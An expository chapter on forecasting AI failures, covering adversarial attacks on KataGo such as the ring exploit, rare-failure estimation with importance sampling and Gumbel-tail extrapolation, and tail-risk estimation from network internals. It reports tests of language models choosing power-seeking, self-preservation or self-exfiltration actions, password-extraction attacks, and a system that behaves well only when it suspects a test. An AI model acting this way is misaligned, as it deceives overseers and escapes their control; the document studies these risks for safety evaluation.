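With 50 trials and a regret of 0.04, the possible error for a probability p of 0.5 rises from 0.072 to 0.116. For a probability of 0.001, it rises from 0.0046 to 0.035, which is 35 times the probability. The last two terms don't depend on p, so they dominate when p is small. Randomising lets an agent hedge between the two options instead of learning exactly which is better.

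Cifuentes also proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, or even nothing at all. The goals have no deadline, so even a robot that sees nothing and wanders at random will eventually find the button and press it as often as required. Its only important decision is the first move, and to make that well it must know the odds. The goals also concern what happens, not what the robot observes, so the robot can succeed without finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only its observations, a robot that always observed the same thing wouldn't need to know the odds. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

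Other approaches to partial observation focus on what the agent can see. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the observer can restart the environment to test the agent repeatedly after the same history. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations, and that imperfect restarts add only a small error.

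Nayebi instead considers agents that bet on future observations, and asks what they must remember. If an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two histories after which the best bets are opposite, it must bet suboptimally after at least one of them. But with an average regret of 0.001, the agent could still confuse such histories in up to about 0.2% of the tests, even if the right bet is at least 90% likely to win after each history. So its memory could contain no record of a warning sign that matters in fewer tests than that.

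The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of alternative sequences, one for each order in which the successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes's remaining result applies to less general agents because it needs only goals with two alternatives, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. For agents that don't randomise and have a regret below ½, the error then shrinks as (log N)/N, faster than 1/√N.

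That faster rate applies as goals become very deep. At moderate depths, the simpler goals can reveal less about rare events. The smallest probability they can detect is where a single success is as likely as N failures in a row. With 50 trials, this is about 5.6%, and the method treats anything rarer as impossible, whereas the original goals can detect probabilities down to about 1.4%.

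## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a second program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the second program. An observer who knew KataGo's goal and its record against strong players would have predicted that KataGo would win.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, each trying to control more of the board. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling the last one. KataGo's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations before choosing its move. The amount of search is usually measured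 in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is zero-sum and its goal is undisputed. Every opponent tries to make the program lose, so they thought average performance should predict worst-case performance. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and idealised versions of this method provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Another reason was an argument that rock-paper-scissors patterns among strategies become rarer in games like Go as the players improve.

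### Training an opponent against a fixed target

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker can do this with any program they can run on positions of their choice, even if they can't see the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to later ones, then to versions with more search.

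The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched program. The new adversary learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. Against the unpatched KataGo, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a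 good home computer.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These percentages are small, but the adversary had never trained against either program and still used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and amateur player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and could use it without a computer's help. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) dates Pelrine's defeat of KataGo to 2022. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

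### Defences and new attacks

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how David Wu, KataGo's creator, responded in December 2022 by starting some of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and with a slightly different ring it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

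*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers won.

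| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
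| After nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

More search helped, but attackers could still beat every defence. After the arms race, KataGo beat every earlier adversary most of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that had not taken part, using 5% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence limited some attacks.

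Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the move.

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But these games came from an adversary trained against a different program. KataGo had also learned to resist that adversary but still lost to new ones.

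Tseng and colleagues conclude that learning to resist any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make a full defence possible. Their newest network dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well KataGo's 2026 networks would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

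### Ratings and exploitability

Go players usually compare their strength by ratings. In the common Elo system, the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

By this formula, an adversary that beats KataGo 97% of the time should be rated about 600 points higher than KataGo. An amateur who usually beats the adversary should be rated even higher, and so should beat KataGo easily. But KataGo beats the amateur, so no set of ratings can fit all three results. A rating summarises results against a player's usual opponents, and it predicts results against a new opponent only if that opponent wins and loses for similar reasons.

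Exploitability is a worst-case measure. It is how much the best possible opponent wins against a player, beyond what that opponent could secure against perfect play. If the players draw colours at random and there are no ties, two perfect players each win half their games, so the exploitability of a policy π is

max over opponents σ of P(σ beats π) − 1/2

Exploitability ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 0.5 for one that some opponent can always beat. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a Go program, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, but any opponent's win rate against the program gives a lower bound. One opponent's win rate in 2022 showed that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 at 4,096 visits.

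Ratings and exploitability can rank programs in opposite orders. At 4,096 visits, the version of KataGo that had been through the arms race lost 66% of its games against the original, a difference of about 115 rating points. But the best attack that Tseng and colleagues report against it at that setting won 59% of games, compared with 97% against the original. The weaker player may well be less exploitable, though the 59% win rate only puts a lower bound of 0.09 on its exploitability and doesn't rule out a much better attack.

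An attack can also reveal a serious weakness without raising this lower bound. Exploitability compares a player's result with the result that perfect play guarantees against any opponent. The adversary that won 47% of games against the May 2023 network did worse than a perfect player would against another perfect player, so its results are no evidence of exploitability. Regret compares a player's result with the best result available against the opponent it actually faced. This adversary relied on the same kind of trick, and a strong player who recognized it should win nearly every game. If so, KataGo's regret against this adversary was close to 0.47.

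### What the goal predicted

A human amateur can easily defend against the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can make the right decision almost every time. A forecaster who knows that KataGo tries to win, and that it is much better than amateurs at finding good moves, would therefore expect it to capture the inner group, and would be wrong about the few moves that decide the game.

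The forecaster was right about KataGo's goal, but KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted a loss, often just one move before the capture. While the estimate was that high, saving the ring seemed to gain almost nothing. The robot in the previous section made the same kind of mistake when it underestimated the risk of sparks. A forecaster who could see KataGo's estimate would have known that KataGo was unlikely to defend the ring promptly, but would have needed another source, such as an amateur's judgement, to learn that the estimate was wrong.

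A network has to count a group's liberties to judge whether the group is safe. In a comment on the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network does this by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This method can give the right total in a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the information can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and judges a ring on the verge of capture to be safe. Wu argued that this account fits KataGo's record of solving similar problems when there is no large ring and consistently failing when there is one.

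Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the failure inside the network. They compared two positions that were identical except that one lacked the stone completing the ring. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed activity in the same channels. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but it doesn't confirm that double counting is the cause.

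The vision transformer also loses, so the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network. This doesn't refute Wu's whole account, because a transformer might still learn a faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may have little reason to explore unusual positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their work, Wu made the related point that rings are rare in self-play and vary in size, in the space inside them and in their links to other groups. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to all these variations, so it has many separate flaws. An attacker stops after finding one or two of them, which would explain why defending against one ring leaves others open.

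The two-stone giveaway has a simpler explanation. When Wu changed the version of the repetition rule that KataGo was playing under, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. The version almost never affects the best move, and the same shape of stones often occurs in ordinary games, where giving the stones away is harmless. The network had apparently learned that the shape is always harmless. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows for this kind of gap, since an imperfect agent may never learn what happens in improbable cases.

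These explanations let a forecaster predict KataGo's errors in positions where a prediction based only on its goal would be wrong. But researchers came up with all of them after an attack had shown which positions to examine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either the passing trick or the ring before.

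### Reasons to assume the worst

KataGo's losses suggest that making a system more capable doesn't by itself make it reliable in the worst case. Whether to judge an AI system by its worst case is a separate question, and people do so for several reasons.

The KataGo example most clearly supports worst-case thinking when somebody is looking for the failure. Rings seldom come up in self-play, so they barely affect KataGo's average results there, but an adversary can force one in game after game. KataGo's self-play average then gives no protection, as with policy C in the first section. The same reasoning applies to an AI system with goals its overseers don't share. If the system searches for a harmful action that they will fail to recognise, it may find one even if very few of its possible actions are harmful.

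Failures may also be common even when nobody is looking for them. Training doesn't aim to produce the most dangerous network possible, so if 1% of the networks it could produce have some flaw, the chance of getting one is 1%. The risk therefore depends on how common the flaw is, and showing that flawed networks exist proves little. In Go, the flaw appears to be common. Few positions contain rings, but several programs were vulnerable to them, including one with a different type of network.

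A project can also depend on avoiding many unlikely failures at once. If it can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Planners are also often too optimistic, which is a reason to shift any forecast towards the bad outcomes.

Some other reasons are about which problems to work on, and they aren't evidence that things will go badly. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is unlikely may still prepare for the worse scenarios, since extra work changes little where success is almost certain. By the same logic, someone who thinks disaster is almost certain should concentrate on scenarios that are better than they expect. A forecaster who treats these planning assumptions as predictions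 will overestimate the danger.

A worst-case standard also has to be achievable. No learning method can predict well in every possible world, because in some worlds the cases it hasn't seen will contradict its predictions. A more sensible aim is low worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a method does than the best alternative. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin, for example, but guessing at random has no regret because no other method would do better on average.

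Perfect play is out of reach in Go too, so Tseng and colleagues compare programs using more modest standards. A program is "human-robust" against a stated set of opponents if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to anticipate the program's blind spots. Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computing an attacker needs to train a successful adversary, and how quickly the program's results improve when it has more time to search. None of the defended versions was human-robust, even when the opponents were limited to those an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of computing.

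### Benign and malign failures

AI safety researchers distinguish benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in a situation it can't handle. Its behaviour may be erratic or help an attacker, but it doesn't consistently serve any goal of the system's own. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

KataGo's losses are benign in this sense, because it was still trying to win and misjudged the position. The mouse from the first section, which runs to the corner instead of the cheese, is a small example of a malign failure. A forecaster who learns the mouse's actual goal can predict where it will go, but could not have predicted KataGo's mistakes by correcting their account of its goal.

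A benign failure could still do great damage if the incompetent system is in charge of something dangerous. Eliminating every benign failure may be impossible, but malign failures are arguably easier to rule out. A malign failure needs competence, and training develops competence only in the parts of a system that do something useful during training. The failure should therefore rely on parts that were already active, where researchers might find them. A gap in knowledge, by contrast, may leave nothing to find until the right input exposes it, as with KataGo's rings. Inspecting a system during training still doesn't guarantee that researchers will recognise everything that could go wrong.

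The boundary between making a mistake and competently pursuing the wrong goal is sometimes unclear. A system might slightly misjudge what people want, then search thousands of plans for the one that best satisfies its estimate. In Go, more search usually reduced the damage from errors because looking further ahead helped KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately. More search can't correct the error if the system scores every outcome by the same mistaken estimate of what people want.

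### States that no deployment would meet

An adversary may find failures in states that would never arise in real use. Wang and colleagues make this objection to another attack on KataGo, which Lan and colleagues published in 2022. That attack added two moves to a position, after which KataGo played badly if it had fewer than 50 visits. But the altered history implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, which it might never do, and an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

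The ring attack is much harder to dismiss. Its positions arise from an empty board through legal moves, and KataGo chooses all its own moves. Pelrine reached them on a public server against somebody else's bot, without computer help. In March 2024, according to the game records on *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine also beat the defended network of December 2023, which was using a single visit per move.

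People can also reach unusual states without meaning any harm, as software users often do when pursuing their own aims. A system with millions of users will encounter many situations that its testers never saw. The objection is strongest where nobody chooses the inputs, as with a program that forecasts the weather. An adversary can still show that such a program has a weakness, but the decision to use it should depend mainly on how often the weakness matters in practice. A deliberate search for failures can also help estimate this.

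## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to run it on a random sample of the tasks it will face and count the failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, a tester with a 95% confidence standard can rule out only the rates for which this chance is below 5%. The rates that remain possible are approximately

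p ≤ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If each failure has a regret of 10,000, that rate would add 30 to the average regret per use. Random testing may therefore not give a reliable estimate of even the average regret when a single loss can be very large.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that decides one crash by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Releasing the car makes sense only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to test the car for about 300 million miles without a crash to be confident that its crash rate is that low.

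The bound is weaker still if conditions may change after the test. If failures can become up to k times as common, the upper limit on their rate after n clean trials rises to 3k/n. With 1,000 clean trials and k = 333, that limit is about 100%, so the test rules out nothing. For this reason, researchers want to estimate failure rates much lower than 1/N, where N is the expected number of uses.

### Testing where failures are likely

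Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes, as many as in training, would still have had about a 7% chance of showing no falls, and most tests are much shorter.

The researchers found falls faster by using data from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. They trained a second network on those early episodes to predict the chance of a fall from the starting pose. They drew a batch of ordinary starting poses, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The search took 33 episodes for the median agent and was typically about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, it took five episodes instead of 1,000 and was typically 198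 times faster.

A simpler search reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It never found a failure for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but not with all the others.

A search shows that failures exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, in which testers run the dangerous starts more often than they would normally occur and then give each failure correspondingly less weight:

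estimated failure rate = average of (usual probability of the start / its probability in the test) × (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise)

If testers run a start 100 times as often as usual, they count each failure from it as 1/100 of a failure. The choice of test frequencies then affects how much the estimate varies but not its average, which is correct as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being tested. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if testers multiply each start's usual frequency by the square root of its chance of failure. If one start is 10,000 times as likely to fail as another, its usual frequency should therefore be multiplied by a number 100 times as large.

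With this method, the researchers needed 750 runs of the racing car to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 runs for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing never produced a fall in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. With importance sampling, they chose an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

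This approach assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same way as its weaker predecessors. If it has a new weakness, the second network may assign a low risk to the starting conditions that expose it, and a limited test will usually underestimate the failure rate.

### Rare answers from language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. The requests used no tricks to get around the training, and an automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

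| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its most probable next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Counts like those in the last column are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of perfectly safe requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often, at least on that model's answers.

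Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling here too. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to give harmful ones, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it half the time. The altered version is then 5,000 times as likely to give that answer, so each occurrence has a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 tries the answer would appear about 250 times, which gives an estimate of (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The original model would most likely have given no harmful answer in 500 tries.

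The method can go wrong if the altered version rarely produces some of the original's harmful answers. Suppose the original has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a one in 20,000 chance of appearing, and the altered version gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 tries. A test with 500 answers will miss the second kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single answer of the second kind has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. Almost every test therefore underestimates the rate, although the average over many tests is correct.

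Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that avoiding this problem generally requires knowing where the failures are, which is what the tester wanted to find out. They add that importance sampling involves causing many failures on purpose, which may be unacceptable if the failures do real damage.

In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for rates of flattery and made-up facts. But innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one request therefore doesn't reliably predict the risk for another, so a forecaster also needs to know how risk varies across requests.

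### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger number of uses. Its Gumbel-tail method first measures the probability p that each test query produces the behaviour in question. A model might behave well throughout the test and still have a p of 0.001 for one query and 0.00001 for another, a difference that a count of zero failures leaves out.

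The next step converts each probability into a risk score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.44 for a probability of 0.00001 to −1.93 for 0.001 and 0.37 for 0.5. The forecaster then takes the ten highest scores and notes how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Let S be the share of queries that reach a given score. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points gives the line

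log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the highest score among n queries, the forecaster extends the line to S = 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converts this score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose the highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 0.001 and the tenth-highest is 0.00001. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten.

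| How rare the query is | Probability that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.00001 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 0.001 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.016 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 0.083 | Forecast |
| One in a million | 0.22 | Forecast |

The first three probabilities are 10^−5, 10^−3 and 10^−1.8. Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, and the forecast assumes that this pattern continues.

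The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line above is approximately straight at high scores.

The result is a forecast of the worst case among n queries drawn at random from the same source as the test. It doesn't cover the worst query that anyone could write, so it can't be relied on when an opponent searches for weaknesses, as the one that beat KataGo did.

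Even if the worst query is fairly safe, small risks can add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues therefore also estimate the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in n queries, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the rarest ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances. They tested versions of the company's Claude models on 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text, rather than any harmful answer.

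The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

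The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since forecasts differed from the true probability by less than 0.02 on average.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Since then, Angell and colleagues have combined importance sampling with extreme value theory, so that forecasts can be based on the probability of any harmful answer, not just one chosen text.

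The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to the high-stakes situations that concern AI safety. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions) that set up a model as an assistant for sales, medicine or some other field. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with two possible actions, one of which showed power-seeking, self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) or self-exfiltration (moving its own weights or important information elsewhere). In Anthropic's example of a power-seeking question, the model chooses between creating new policies for an organisation and analysing the existing ones.

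The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These averages include questions for which some prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. For the remaining questions, where a forecast is most useful, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

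The Gumbel-tail method had a clearer advantage in forecasting how many prompts would make the model choose a misaligned action. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline.

These forecasts all extrapolate from how strongly other prompts affected the model's answers. They don't attribute a goal to the model, and they would work equally well if its misaligned answers served no single purpose. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely. They also didn't test the method on queries from a different source, or on the billions that a popular model handles.

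### Sources of error and the missed failure type

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from. For the riskiest task in a deployment,

forecast score − actual score = rank error + curvature error − missed-type gap + remainder

The rank error occurs even if the true relationship is a perfectly straight line. Random scatter in the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches a higher score at any given rarity. One unit here is the amount the true score rises when the number of tasks grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the true score rises by 4.6 units, and the forecast is about 1.5 units too high on average. Each further tenfold increase adds 2.3 units to the true score but about 3.0 to the forecast. This bias towards caution is consistent with the results of Jones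 and colleagues, in which only 34% of forecasts were too low.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using several scores, such as reply length and toxicity. With tests of 5,000 conversations and deployments of 50,000, the average error ranged from 0.66 units too low for one score to 2.46 units too high for another. They suggest that some forecasts were too high because the line did not account for the scores' upper limit.

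The missed-type gap is the most serious source of error. It arises when the tasks include a rare type with much higher risk than the rest, and the test happens to contain none of them. Suppose this type makes up three in 10,000 tasks. The chance that a test of 100 tasks misses it is

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

and the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 uses is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

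Both happen together about 92% of the time. When they do, the fitted line depends only on ordinary tasks, so the forecast is the same whether the rare type is harmless or disastrous.

Suppose a forecast based on the ordinary tasks puts the largest regret in 10,000 uses at 0.2, but every task of the rare type has a regret of 10. The forecast is too low by a factor of 50, although the rare type adds only 0.003 to the average regret. Policy C from the first section has no regret outside its bad state, so a test that misses this state provides no trend to extrapolate.

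A test would need about 10,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including the rare type even once. One or two examples might not be enough for a good forecast, because each one can change the fitted line a great deal. The line would describe the rare type's own risks if that type supplied all ten of the highest scores, but a test would need about 33,000 tasks to include ten examples on average. Better statistics can't replace the missing examples, because a correction learned from past forecasts can remove a consistent error but can't reveal whether this particular test has missed something.

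### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. One of their experiments used regret as the risk score. An agent had ten moves to cross an 8-by-8 grid to a goal at least five steps away. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The agent could see the traps, and the penalty for reaching one equaled the reward for reaching the goal. The grid was simple enough to calculate the agent's exact regret in every layout. The forecaster received the regret in 96 test layouts and had to predict the highest regret among 1,920 deployment layouts. The test set contains no trap layouts about 86% of the time, while the deployment set contains at least one about 95% of the time.

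During training, the researchers repeatedly split a pool of layouts at random into a small test and a large deployment, made the forecast, and adjusted the agent to reduce the squared forecast error. In its basic form, this often made models predictable by making them fail badly on ordinary tasks too, so that their worst failures were no longer a surprise. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would increase the risk on a task. When a forecast was too low for a trap layout, the agent could then directly reduce the error only by learning to handle that layout better.

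They compared this with ordinary training aimed at reducing average regret on the same layouts, and with a simple correction that rescales and shifts the forecast. The table shows results on layouts the agent had not trained on.

| Method | Worst regret, as a share of the original agent's | Reduction in squared forecast error | The same, with the correction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 100% | 6 times | – |
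| Ordinary training | 38% | 15 times | 26 times |
| Training for predictability | 29% | 14 times | 52 times |

Training for predictability also reduced worst-case regret more than ordinary training did. Its forecasts were better than ordinary training's only with the correction, probably because the errors that remained were regular enough for a simple correction to remove.

The other experiment gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and instructed it not to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks to extract the password. Both kinds of training made even the worst leak extremely improbable. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training cut it by a factor of less than 20, even with the correction. Training for predictability also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts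 less than a hundredth as much. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4 over three runs. The larger model's failures were already easier to forecast, which left less room for improvement.

In both experiments, the training data included the rare failure type. There were 20 pools of 2,016 layouts, each containing about three trap layouts on average. The results show that an agent can learn to handle a known type of failure in a way that makes small tests more reliable. They are weaker evidence about a type of failure missing from both the training data and the test. Schwarzer and Niekum call the experiments proofs of concept and leave naturally occurring rare failures to future work.

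### Estimates from a network's internals

Importance sampling needs examples of failure, and the Gumbel-tail method needs at least some queries with a measurable risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Suppose an AI system does something catastrophic only when 20 features of its internal activity are all strong at once, and each is strong for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

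(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

If 20 features are each active on one in 100 inputs, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is one in 10^40, which is too small for any random test to measure. If the same inputs activated all 20 features, the probability would be one in 100. A useful method would therefore have to detect how the features are related as well as how common each of them is.

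More generally, the proposal starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activity in the network layer by layer, from the first layer to the output. One simple version describes each layer by the average activity of its units and how the units vary together. The distribution at the last layer then gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. This is the mechanism-based prediction described in the first section, applied to a whole distribution of inputs instead of a single input.

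The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned about an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and does harm later. Such a system might pass every test, but it would probably have some tiny chance of mistaking a test for real use. A good estimator could detect this chance without waiting for the mistake to occur. A rough estimate could be enough, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless system to take by accident. But the method also requires a program that reliably recognises catastrophic actions, and the Center says it doesn't know how to build one.

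Early results were modest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity worked better than random sampling, but importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to the output, worked best.

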